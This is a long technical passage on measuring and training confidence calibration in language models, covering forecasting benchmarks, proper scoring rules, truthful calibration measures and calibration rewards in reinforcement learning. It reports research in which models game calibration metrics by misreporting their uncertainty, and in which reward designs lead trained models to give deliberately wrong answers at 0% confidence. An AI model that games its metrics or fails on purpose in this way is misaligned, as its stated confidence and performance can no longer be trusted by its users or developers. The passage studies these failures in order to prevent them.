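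In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.4, were close to chance on yes/no questions and substantially overconfident when forecasting scientific advances.

GPT-5.2's last place on KalshiBench also looks unrepresentative. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 150 Kalshi markets, and GPT-5.2 had the third-best Brier score.

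Studies that varied the amount of reasoning don't support a general rule that more reasoning harms calibration. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models forecast quantities by giving a range that should contain the true value. With more reasoning, the share of Opus 4.5's ranges that contained it rose from about 65% to 73%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found the effect of reasoning small and inconsistent. No model's 95% ranges contained the true value more than 44% of the time, and models without reasoning were about as overconfident as those with it.

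ForecastBench, a larger benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks forecasters by a version of the Brier score, so its leaderboard can't show whether models are overconfident. It also compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

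### Which events have markets

Market questions avoid the distortion in Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were chosen because models had failed them, but they are not a random sample of future events. Exchanges list events that are uncertain and newsworthy enough to attract traders, and benchmark builders often filter them further. Lee and colleagues, for example, required at least $5,000 of trading in each market. A model's calibration on such questions may not carry over to a user's questions about a delivery date or a medical test.

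Outcomes are also more often "no" than "yes", since many markets concern whether something will change by a deadline or whether one of many candidates will win. "No" outcomes made up 58% of the full KalshiBench set and 73% of TimeSeek. Always answering "no" would have been right on 60% of the KalshiBench sample, only 4 to 9 points below the models' accuracy. A model that leans towards "no" can therefore look skilful on one set and poor on another with a different share of "no" outcomes.

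Related questions are a further problem because their outcomes depend on each other. Suppose one election decides the outcome of ten markets, and a calibrated forecaster gives each event a 70% chance. The ten questions then provide only one observation, so either all ten events happen and the forecaster looks underconfident by 30 points, or none do and it looks overconfident by 70.

If N questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. For example, 300 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 136 independent questions.

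The groups can be much larger. *Prophet Arena* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*) had 72,136 markets but only 1,367 events, an average of 53 markets per event. Many of these markets are mutually exclusive, such as one for each team that might win a basketball championship. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of 30 teams a 1/30 chance gets an average Brier score of 0.032 whichever team wins, which looks excellent beside the scores above but shows no skill.

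KalshiBench limits correlation between questions by taking at most two from each recurring series, but all 300 outcomes fell within 46 days, so the same news could affect many of them. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes another remedy, giving less weight to highly correlated questions in tournaments. An evaluator can also calculate the margin of error by resampling whole events instead of single questions.

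Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because different models tend to make large errors on the same events. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on events after the cutoff.

### A 3% event that happens

Forecasting platforms use different proper scores. Good Judgment Open compares a forecaster's Brier score with the community's average, according to *Scoring Rules*. Metaculus uses log scores to reward accuracy on consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

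Suppose the market probability of an event is 3%, two forecasters say 1% and 10%, and the event happens. The table gives each forecast's loss and its expected loss if the true chance was 3%.

| Forecast | Squared: happens | Squared: doesn't | Squared: expected | Log: happens | Log: doesn't | Log: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.0295 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 3.51 | 0.030 | 0.135 |
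| 10% | 0.810 | 0.0100 | 0.0340 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.171 |

The 10% forecast now does best on both scores, although a single event can't show that the market's 3% was wrong. The 1% forecast does worse than the market by 0.039 on squared loss and by 1.10 on log loss. Averaged over 300 questions, these differences shrink to about 0.0001 and 0.004. The difference between 1% and 3% therefore has almost no effect on average squared loss, even when the unlikely event happens.

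If the true chance was 3%, the market scores best in the long run under both squared loss and log loss. The 10% forecast is off by 7 points and the 1% forecast by 2, so the 10% forecast adds about 12 times as much expected squared loss. Under log loss the ratio is only about 3, because log loss penalises the 1% forecast more heavily for understating the chance by a factor of three.

Log loss still requires many events. An evaluator would need about 1,200 independent events of this kind under squared loss, or about 840 under log loss, for the expected difference between the 1% forecaster and the market to equal two standard errors. Log loss penalises a wrong 1% forecast more heavily, but it also makes the average score vary more by chance.

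Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log loss on a single forecast there cannot exceed 6.9. Absolute loss would rank the three forecasts in the wrong order, with expected losses of 0.039 for 1%, 0.058 for 3% and 0.124 for 10%.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Subtracting the market's loss from each score can change the forecasters' ranking only if they answer different questions. It matters then because a forecaster who picks easy questions will have a low Brier score. Metaculus addresses this with its Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If the only other forecast in the example above was 3%, a forecast of 10% would earn 120 points and a forecast of 1% would lose 110.

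Lee and colleagues calculate a skill score as 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's. For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, it fell from +0.167 just after markets opened to −0.829 just before they closed. Dividing by a smaller market score can cause part of such a fall. If a model's Brier score is 0.017 worse than the market's, its skill score is −0.085 when the market scores 0.20 but −0.85 when the market scores 0.02. Also reporting the difference between the two Brier scores would show how far the model's forecasts had fallen behind the market's.

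*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecaster can improve on a well-calibrated market's Brier score by only 0.01 to 0.03, so detecting the improvement takes many questions. A score relative to the market can also hide differences in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four models made similar predictions for the 104 matches and none beat the betting market, but that their calibration differed sharply.

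ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty.

Suppose one forecaster scores 0.06 on questions where the market scores 0.05, and another scores 0.19 on questions where the market scores 0.20. If the average difficulty is 0.125, their adjusted scores are 0.135 and 0.115, so the second forecaster moves ahead.

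In the benchmark described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the difficulty of a question taken from a market is the market's Brier score on that question. Questions that the benchmark generates from sources such as economic statistics have no market price, so a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a question effect and a forecaster effect, and estimates both from all the forecasters' results. Two forecasters who answered none of the same questions can then be compared through others who answered some of each one's questions.

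This adjustment assumes that an advantage on hard questions is worth the same as an equal advantage on easy ones. TimeSeek casts doubt on this assumption because it found that Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market on toss-ups but did much worse than the market when the price was near 0% or 100%. A forecaster like this will get a better adjusted score if more of its questions are toss-ups.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the average into a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index is absolute loss on a reversed scale, so it rewards extreme forecasts. With ten independent questions, the best forecast to report is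 already close to what the forecaster believes. The leaderboard takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

The claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters relies heavily on the difficulty adjustment, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newest systems answered entirely different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises this objection, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

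Another complication is that ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on market questions, so they can copy it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions.

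## The averaged two-bin error: a calibration measure that rewards honest reports

The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to rank forecasters, mixes calibration with accuracy and discrimination. Binned errors measure calibration alone, but a reporter can sometimes lower them by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value on a finite set of questions is lowest when the reporter states the true chances. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this requirement and showed that ECE and its common relatives fail it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) then gave a simple measure that meets it exactly, provided the questions come as a batch with independent outcomes.

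### How honesty can raise ECE

In an example from Hartline, Hu and Wu, the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest reporter states each chance exactly, so no two reports are the same. If the evaluator calculates ECE without bins, each group contains a single answer, and ECE is the same as absolute loss. Each answer has an accuracy of 0 or 1 and a confidence between 1/3 and 2/3, so every gap is at least 1/3, and the average is about 0.48.

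A reporter that states 50% on every question puts all the answers in one group, so its ECE is the chance difference between its accuracy and 50%. This averages about 0.04 with 100 questions and 0.004 with 10,000. Even a reporter that always states 51%, and so is slightly miscalibrated, has a much lower ECE than the honest reporter.

Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the 100-question quiz, the honest reporter had an ECE of about 0.04 and the constant reporter about 0.03, both from luck alone. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a reporter's reports with their average never raises its ECE (binned or not) or its smooth calibration error, whatever the outcomes.

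A difference of 0.01 hardly matters between models with an ECE of 0.3, but it can change the ranking of well-calibrated ones. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, fitted a correction to stated confidence that reduced ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. At that level, merging a model's reports could lower its ECE as much as better calibration would.

### Why squared loss isn't a calibration measure

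Squared loss is truthful, like every proper scoring rule. But Hartline and colleagues also require a calibration measure to approach zero for a calibrated reporter (completeness) and stay above zero for a miscalibrated one (soundness) as the number of questions grows. Squared loss is not complete, because the honest reporter in the example above has an expected squared loss of 0.24 however many questions it answers.

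### Two groups and a random cut

To calculate the averaged two-bin error, an evaluator draws a cut point q at random between 0 and 1. Answers with confidence below q form one group and the rest form the other. In each group, the evaluator adds up report minus outcome (r − y) and squares the total. The error is the sum of the two squares, divided by the square of the number of questions N and averaged over all cut points:

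average over q of [(sum of r − y where r < q)² + (sum of r − y where r ≥ q)²] / N²

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%, and only the second and third are right. The values of r − y are +0.3, −0.5, −0.2 and +0.9. The groups change only when the cut passes one of the four confidences, so five cases cover every possible cut.

| Cut point | Probability of this cut | Sum below | Sum above | Total of the squares |
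|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.382. Dividing by 4² gives an error of 0.024.

With one group instead of two, the result would be the square of the signed gap, and overconfidence on some answers could cancel underconfidence on others. A cut that separates the two kinds of answer reveals both errors. Averaging over cut points also makes the measure continuous, so a tiny change in a report can't cause the large change in error that can occur when an answer moves between fixed bins.

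### Why no report can beat the truth

Let p be the true chance that an answer is right. In any group of answers, the sum of r − y has an expected value equal to the sum of r − p. Its variance is the sum of p(1 − p), because the variances of independent outcomes add up. The expected square of a quantity is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so for each group

expected squared sum = (sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

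When the evaluator adds the two groups together, the variance terms always give the same total, because every question is in one group or the other. The expected error is therefore

two-bin error measured against the true chances + (sum of p(1 − p) over all questions) / N².

The first term can't be negative, and it is zero for an honest reporter. A reporter can change which answers share a group, but it can't change the second term.

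The usual squared binned error lacks this property because it divides each group's squared sum by the group's size. In the 100-question quiz, the sum of p(1 − p) is 4.5 for the easy half and 12 for the hard half. The honest reporter has two groups of 50, so luck adds (4.5/50 + 12/50)/100, or 0.0033, to its expected error. The constant reporter has one group of 100, so luck adds (16.5/100)/100, or 0.00165. The constant reporter therefore halves its expected error by hiding the difference between easy and hard questions.

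If all the bins hold the same number of answers, dividing by their size doesn't change the ranking, so a squared error with equal-count bins is truthful too. The metric for Humanity's Last Exam is similar. It squares the gaps in bins of about 100 answers each, but then takes a square root, which the proof doesn't cover.

The table gives expected values for the four reporters in the quiz, with the effect of luck included in all three columns.

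| | ECE | Squared loss | Averaged two-bin error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (90% and 60%) | 0.04 | 0.165 | 0.00165 |
| Constant (75%) | 0.03 | 0.1875 | 0.00165 |
| Overconfident (99% and 80%) | 0.145 | 0.189 | 0.0210 |
| Certain (100%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0642 |

The proof fails if outcomes depend on each other, as they often do in prediction markets. Suppose one coin toss decides two questions, so that both events happen or neither does. An honest forecaster says 50% for both and has a two-bin error of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for one and 80% for the other has an error of 0.202, because the cut often puts the two misses in different bins, and the sum of their squares is smaller than the square of their sum.

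### Discrimination and scale

The honest and constant reporters tie on the averaged two-bin error in the quiz, so the metric doesn't reward discrimination there. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty has a strict advantage if the questions are a random sample and the reporter must fix its rule before seeing which ones come up. In that case, a calibrated reporter's expected error is its expected squared loss divided by N. With 100 questions drawn from an equal mix of easy and hard ones, the expected error is 0.00165 for the honest reporter and 0.001875 for the constant one. Chance variation in the difference between their errors is about six times the expected difference. More questions wouldn't help, because both shrink at the same rate. An evaluator who cares about discrimination still needs squared loss or AUROC.

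The scale is also unfamiliar. A reporter that is overconfident by 14.5 points has an error of only 0.021. One remedy is to multiply the error by the number of questions and compare the result with the squared loss. The two should be about equal for a calibrated reporter, but the overconfident reporter's result is 2.1, 11 times its squared loss.

This comparison is only rough for a single test because the error varies a lot by chance. Hartline and colleagues show that on a test of N questions, a calibrated reporter's error is at most 1/N (0.01 for 100 questions) with probability at least 3/4. They also show that the smallest miscalibration the measure can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and that no other measure can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

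### When the model also chooses the answer

The proof takes the answers as given, but a language model usually chooses its own. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can lower its error through this choice. Suppose that on every multiple-choice question a model gives one option a 50% chance, two others 25% each and the last one 0%, and that these probabilities are correct. If it picks the best option and states 50%, its expected two-bin error is 0.25/N. If it picks one of the 25% options and states 25%, its expected error falls to 0.1875/N. Both reports are honest about the chosen answer, but the worse answer gets the lower error because its outcome is more predictable.

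Lu and colleagues remove this incentive by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by N. The totals become 0.75/N for the best option and 0.9375/N for the worse one. The correction is at most 1/N, so it barely affects the comparison between a calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one. An evaluator who holds the answers fixed, as the CalibratedMath researchers did, doesn't need the correction.

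They tested truthful errors only on image classifiers. For saved versions of one small classifier, they checked how closely each calibration error followed the share of images misclassified. When they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5, the rank correlation for standard ECE fell from 0.97 to −0.28, so more accurate versions tended to look worse calibrated. For the corrected squared error, the correlation stayed positive but was far from stable, falling from 0.998 to 0.27. It was more stable for a truthful error that scores the probability of every class, not just the chosen one, falling only from 0.99 to 0.88.

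These ranking results require models that are already nearly calibrated, and Lu and colleagues warn that they may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Evaluators of language models don't seem to have adopted the averaged two-bin error. In September 2026, about a year after the measure appeared, Wang and colleagues still measured calibration with ECE and the Brier score.

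### Questions that arrive in sequence

But a forecaster that learns each outcome before making its next report can use later reports to compensate for earlier bad luck. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with events in blocks of three. The forecaster knows that the first event in each block is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens.

An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 events, its 50% reports cover 100 coin tosses, which rarely split exactly evenly, so its ECE averages about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the toss comes up heads, it reports 50% again for the event that never happens; if tails, it does so for the event that always happens. Exactly half of the events it rates at 50% then happen, so its ECE is zero, and its averaged two-bin error would be zero too. It achieves this by claiming uncertainty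 about outcomes it knows, which doubles its expected squared loss from 0.083 to 0.167.

Haghtalab and colleagues' solution is the subsampled smooth calibration error. The evaluator tosses a coin for each event to decide whether to keep it, calculates smooth calibration error on the events kept, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster can no longer cancel an earlier miss exactly, because the evaluator may keep only one of the two events. In the example, the honest and strategic forecasters both have an expected error of about 0.009 per event.

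In general, the measure guarantees only that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve, so lying may still reduce the error, but only by a limited factor. Ordinary smooth calibration error has no such limit. For any independent events with probabilities not close to 0 or 1, an honest forecaster's total error grows like the square root of the number of events, while a strategic forecaster can keep its total far smaller.

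A separate result from Haghtalab and colleagues covers an opponent who sees all earlier reports and outcomes before choosing the next outcome. There may be no true chances for the forecaster to know in this setting, but they show that it can still make its subsampled error per event shrink in proportion to 1/√N against any such opponent. No forecaster can guarantee that rate for ECE.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in the sequential setting, even when all the outcomes are independent. For example, a forecaster might face ten coin tosses followed by ten events that are certain to happen. It honestly reports a 50% chance of heads for each toss, but once in 1,024 times all ten come up tails. If it then honestly reports 100% for each certain event, its two-bin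 error is 0.0625. If it reports 50% for those events instead, half of its twenty 50% forecasts come true and its error is zero. Any measure that gives well-calibrated forecasts a low error will reward dishonest reports in some rare situation like this.

Gokul and colleagues make the temptation to misreport extremely small. They subtract an allowance for luck from a calibration error such as smooth calibration error, count any negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of squared loss. With enough events, an honest forecaster's expected error is then almost exactly the lowest possible. But the allowance makes the measure less sensitive. With 10,000 events, one version their theorem permits would count a smooth calibration error of up to 0.1 as zero.

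### U-calibration

A good score under one proper scoring rule doesn't protect everyone who relies on the forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all events happen. A forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Now suppose a user must bet on every event. A bet that it will happen wins $90 or loses $10, and a bet that it won't happen wins $10 or loses $90. A user who relies on the 50% base rate always bets that the event will happen and makes $40 per event on average. A user who trusts the forecaster makes only $30, because the forecaster sometimes assigns 0% to events that happen.

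U-calibration error is a forecaster's largest regret under any proper scoring rule with a bounded range, a condition that excludes log loss. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss from always reporting the base rate. If the U-calibration error is small, no user would have done much better by ignoring the forecasts and relying on the base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that considering only users with a single threshold gives this maximum, the U-calibration error, to within a factor of two. For the overconfident reporter in the 100-question quiz, the worst-off of these users has a threshold just under 0.8. They would rely on all 100 answers and waste about $2,000 on the 25 wrong ones. With the constant reporter's 75%, they would check every answer and waste about $1,500.

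A low total ECE guarantees a low U-calibration error, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a forecaster reports 50% for a set of events, half of which happen, and then moves each report a different tiny amount towards the actual outcome. Every report is now unique, so the unbinned ECE jumps from zero to nearly 0.5, even though the forecasts are slightly better and no user is worse off.

U-calibration isn't truthful either. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) found that it can reward a forecaster for exaggerating its uncertainty. Their alternative, step calibration error, adds up outcome minus report for all reports at or below a cut point, then takes the largest absolute total across all cut points. It resembles the averaged two-bin error but uses the worst cut point instead of the average. It also limits every user's regret. Qiao and Zhao make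 it approximately truthful by dropping events at random, as before.

When outcomes are independent, an honest forecaster's error on this subsampled version is within a constant factor of the best possible. When outcomes can depend on earlier ones, no measure can limit every user's regret, give fair-coin forecasts a low error and be even approximately truthful in all cases. The difficulty arises because users' decisions change abruptly at a threshold, and a worst-case sequence of events can have true chances exactly at that threshold. Qiao and Zhao show that small random shifts in the true chances remove most of the problem. The guarantee weakens only slowly as the shifts get smaller.

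### Which setting a benchmark resembles

A fixed benchmark resembles the batch setting. Even if the evaluator asks the questions one at a time, the model normally doesn't learn whether its earlier answers were right, so it can't compensate for them. The averaged two-bin error is exactly truthful here if the outcomes are independent and the evaluator holds the answers fixed or adds the correction. But like squared loss, it rewards reporting the chances that hold for the questions on the test, even if the builders chose those questions because models had failed them, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam.

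Some evaluations are sequential. An agent may receive a mark after each task, or a forecasting system may see last month's events resolve before it makes this month's forecasts. If the evaluator scores all the reports together, a system can improve its apparent calibration by offsetting past errors. Collecting every report before revealing any outcome restores the batch setting. Where that isn't possible, squared loss remains exactly truthful, because it scores each report separately, so a later report can't cancel an earlier error.

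## Training on the score: squared, log and absolute loss as rewards

Training on a poor metric changes the model, whereas evaluating with one only produces a misleading ranking. In reinforcement learning, the developer assigns a reward to each output, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the 100-question quiz, the reporter that claimed certainty got the best score under absolute loss. Used as a reward, absolute loss would push any model that is usually right towards claiming certainty.

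Training can also change the model's answers, and some rewards that are strictly proper for confidence pay a model to answer wrongly.

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost every question. Its ECE was 0.37, and its AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance.

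### Three methods

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses log loss as the reward. The model answers a trivia question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence. The researchers clip confidence at 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the reward finite. With only eleven values available, log loss makes the model cautious near the top of the scale. Stating 10 earns more than stating 9 only if the answer has at least a 98% chance of being right, compared with 95% under squared loss.

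ConfTuner, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, uses squared loss without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every possible value. If w(i) is the probability of writing i%, the loss is

sum over i of w(i) × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + v, where m and v are the mean and variance of the model's distribution over confidence values. The variance term matters because a model that writes 0% half the time and 100% the other half has the right mean for a 50% question, but its expected loss is 0.5 instead of 0.25. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest q. Unlike the training in CalibratedMath, ConfTuner needs no accuracy labels for groups of questions. It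 used 2,000 responses and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty in writing and states a confidence r. The whole output is rewarded with correctness y minus the squared loss (r − y)². They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from each, so that the training set would include questions the model could answer only from memory.

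The table shows each method's effect on an open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The starting point is the untrained model for the first two methods and, for RLCR, the model trained only for correctness. The rows use different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| | ECE, training domain | AUROC, training domain | ECE, other question sets | AUROC, other question sets |
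|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.365 → 0.204 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| ConfTuner | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed under Rewarding Doubt (63.1% before and after) or RLCR (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for correctness alone). RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model and 0.235 for a model with RLCR's accuracy that always reports 62.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was still 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

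A proper reward determines which reported probability scores best on average, but training may not get the model to report it. ConfTuner reduced the HotpotQA ECE of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 0.631 to 0.421. After Rewarding Doubt, Qwen2.5-3B had a high AUROC of 0.91 but an ECE of 0.148.

### When the model also chooses the answer

Suppose the model can choose between answers with different chances of being right. If an answer has probability q of being right, a proper score gives the highest expected reward for stating a confidence of q. This maximum expected reward depends only on q, so we can check whether it always rises as q does.

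- Correctness minus squared loss: q − q(1 − q) = q²
- Correctness minus log loss: q − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of q
- Correctness minus absolute loss: 0 if q is below one half, and 2q − 1 if it is above

In the last line, the model reports 0% or 100%, so its expected loss is q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller.

| Chance that the answer is right | 0% | 25% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
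|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness − squared loss | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Correctness − 2 × squared loss | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Correctness − log loss | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Correctness − absolute loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Squared loss only | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |

Only the first row rises all the way from left to right. The first column matters because a model can almost always produce an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as "Unknown" or an empty response. Under correctness minus log loss, that answer earns zero when given with 0% confidence, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns −0.19 on average. The model therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under absolute loss,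 an answer with a 45% chance of being right earns no more on average than one that is sure to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues derive the general condition. If q rises slightly while the stated confidence r stays the same, some wrong answers become right, so the expected reward increases only if a right answer receives a higher reward than a wrong one at that confidence. With correctness minus squared loss, the difference is 2r, which is never negative. With log loss instead of squared loss, it is 1 + ln(r/(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below 27%. At 1% confidence, a right answer receives a reward of −3.6 and a wrong one −0.01.

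Rewarding calibration alone is worse still, because a model gets the same reward for a wrong answer given 0% confidence as for a right answer given 100%. Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model on squared loss alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. This reward therefore produces the always-wrong but calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues described.

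### Deliberate failure in practice

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with many such rewards. The table gives the resulting accuracy on two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard | HotpotQA |
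|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness − squared loss | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared loss | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness − log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log loss | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Squared loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

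How much accuracy falls depends on the questions. Using correctness minus log loss as the reward barely reduced accuracy on the complete HotpotQA, so a developer who tested only on that version would have missed the problem. With paragraphs missing, the same reward reduced accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions and nine-tenths on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. Doubling squared loss reduced accuracy less there, and in theory it rewards giving up only when the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

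A reward that favours deliberate failure doesn't always produce it. Damani and colleagues trained their larger model with correctness minus log loss on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and it reached 59.5% accuracy on the complete questions, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But on an artificial task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model trained with log loss almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The prompt had offered that option, which probably made it easier to find. The model trained with squared loss was right 34.4% of the time.

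The 65% threshold is a side effect of combining log loss with a bonus of exactly 1. Nobody chose it to suit users' needs, although some developers might welcome a model that writes "Unknown" instead of guessing. The reward is also the same for "Unknown" and for a plausible falsehood if the stated confidence is 0% in both cases.

### Which remedies work

Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem by fixing the answer, so the reward can't change which answer the model gives. Damani and colleagues tried this with squared loss, applying the reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point. Rewarding Doubt reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, so fixing the answer doesn't rule out good discrimination.

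Clipping caps the loss but isn't enough by itself. With clipping at 0.1%, a right answer at the lowest confidence still loses 6.9, far more than a correctness bonus of 1 can offset. For that bonus to be enough, confidence would have to be clipped to between 27% and 73%, which would make most of the scale useless.

If log loss has a smaller weight, mild clipping is enough. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which only requires clipping probabilities to between about 0.5% and 99.5%. Even without clipping, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a higher expected reward at this weight only when the best available answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being correct. In their experiments, accuracy matched that of the correctness-only reward. For squared loss, any weight up to 1 is safe.

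The correctness bonus can also depend on confidence. One of their rewards gives r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated at 99% earns −3.6, so the reward keeps log loss's heavy penalty for confident mistakes. But a right answer never earns less than zero, and a better answer always earns more. This reward worked well on most of the question sets, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when training rewarded correctness alone. Removing the incentive to give wrong answers therefore doesn't guarantee that training will preserve accuracy.

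Different proper rewards can also leave models with different biases when training is imperfect. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalise overstating a probability less than understating it by the same amount, and others that do the reverse. Under all of them, reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, yet the trained models generally erred in the direction that was penalised less.

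### An absolute-loss reward with a smoothed target

At least one training method, DCPO (2026), uses absolute differences. Tan and colleagues note that it rewards closeness to a smoothed measure of accuracy and that this reward isn't proper. The target combines whether the answer was right with the share of the model's other attempts at the question that were right. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the model gets a question right 70% of the time. The target is then about 85% when the answer is right and 35% when it is wrong. The best report under absolute loss is the median, 85%, whereas under squared loss it is the mean, 70%. Without smoothing, the best report under absolute loss would be 100%, so smoothing halves the exaggeration in this example.

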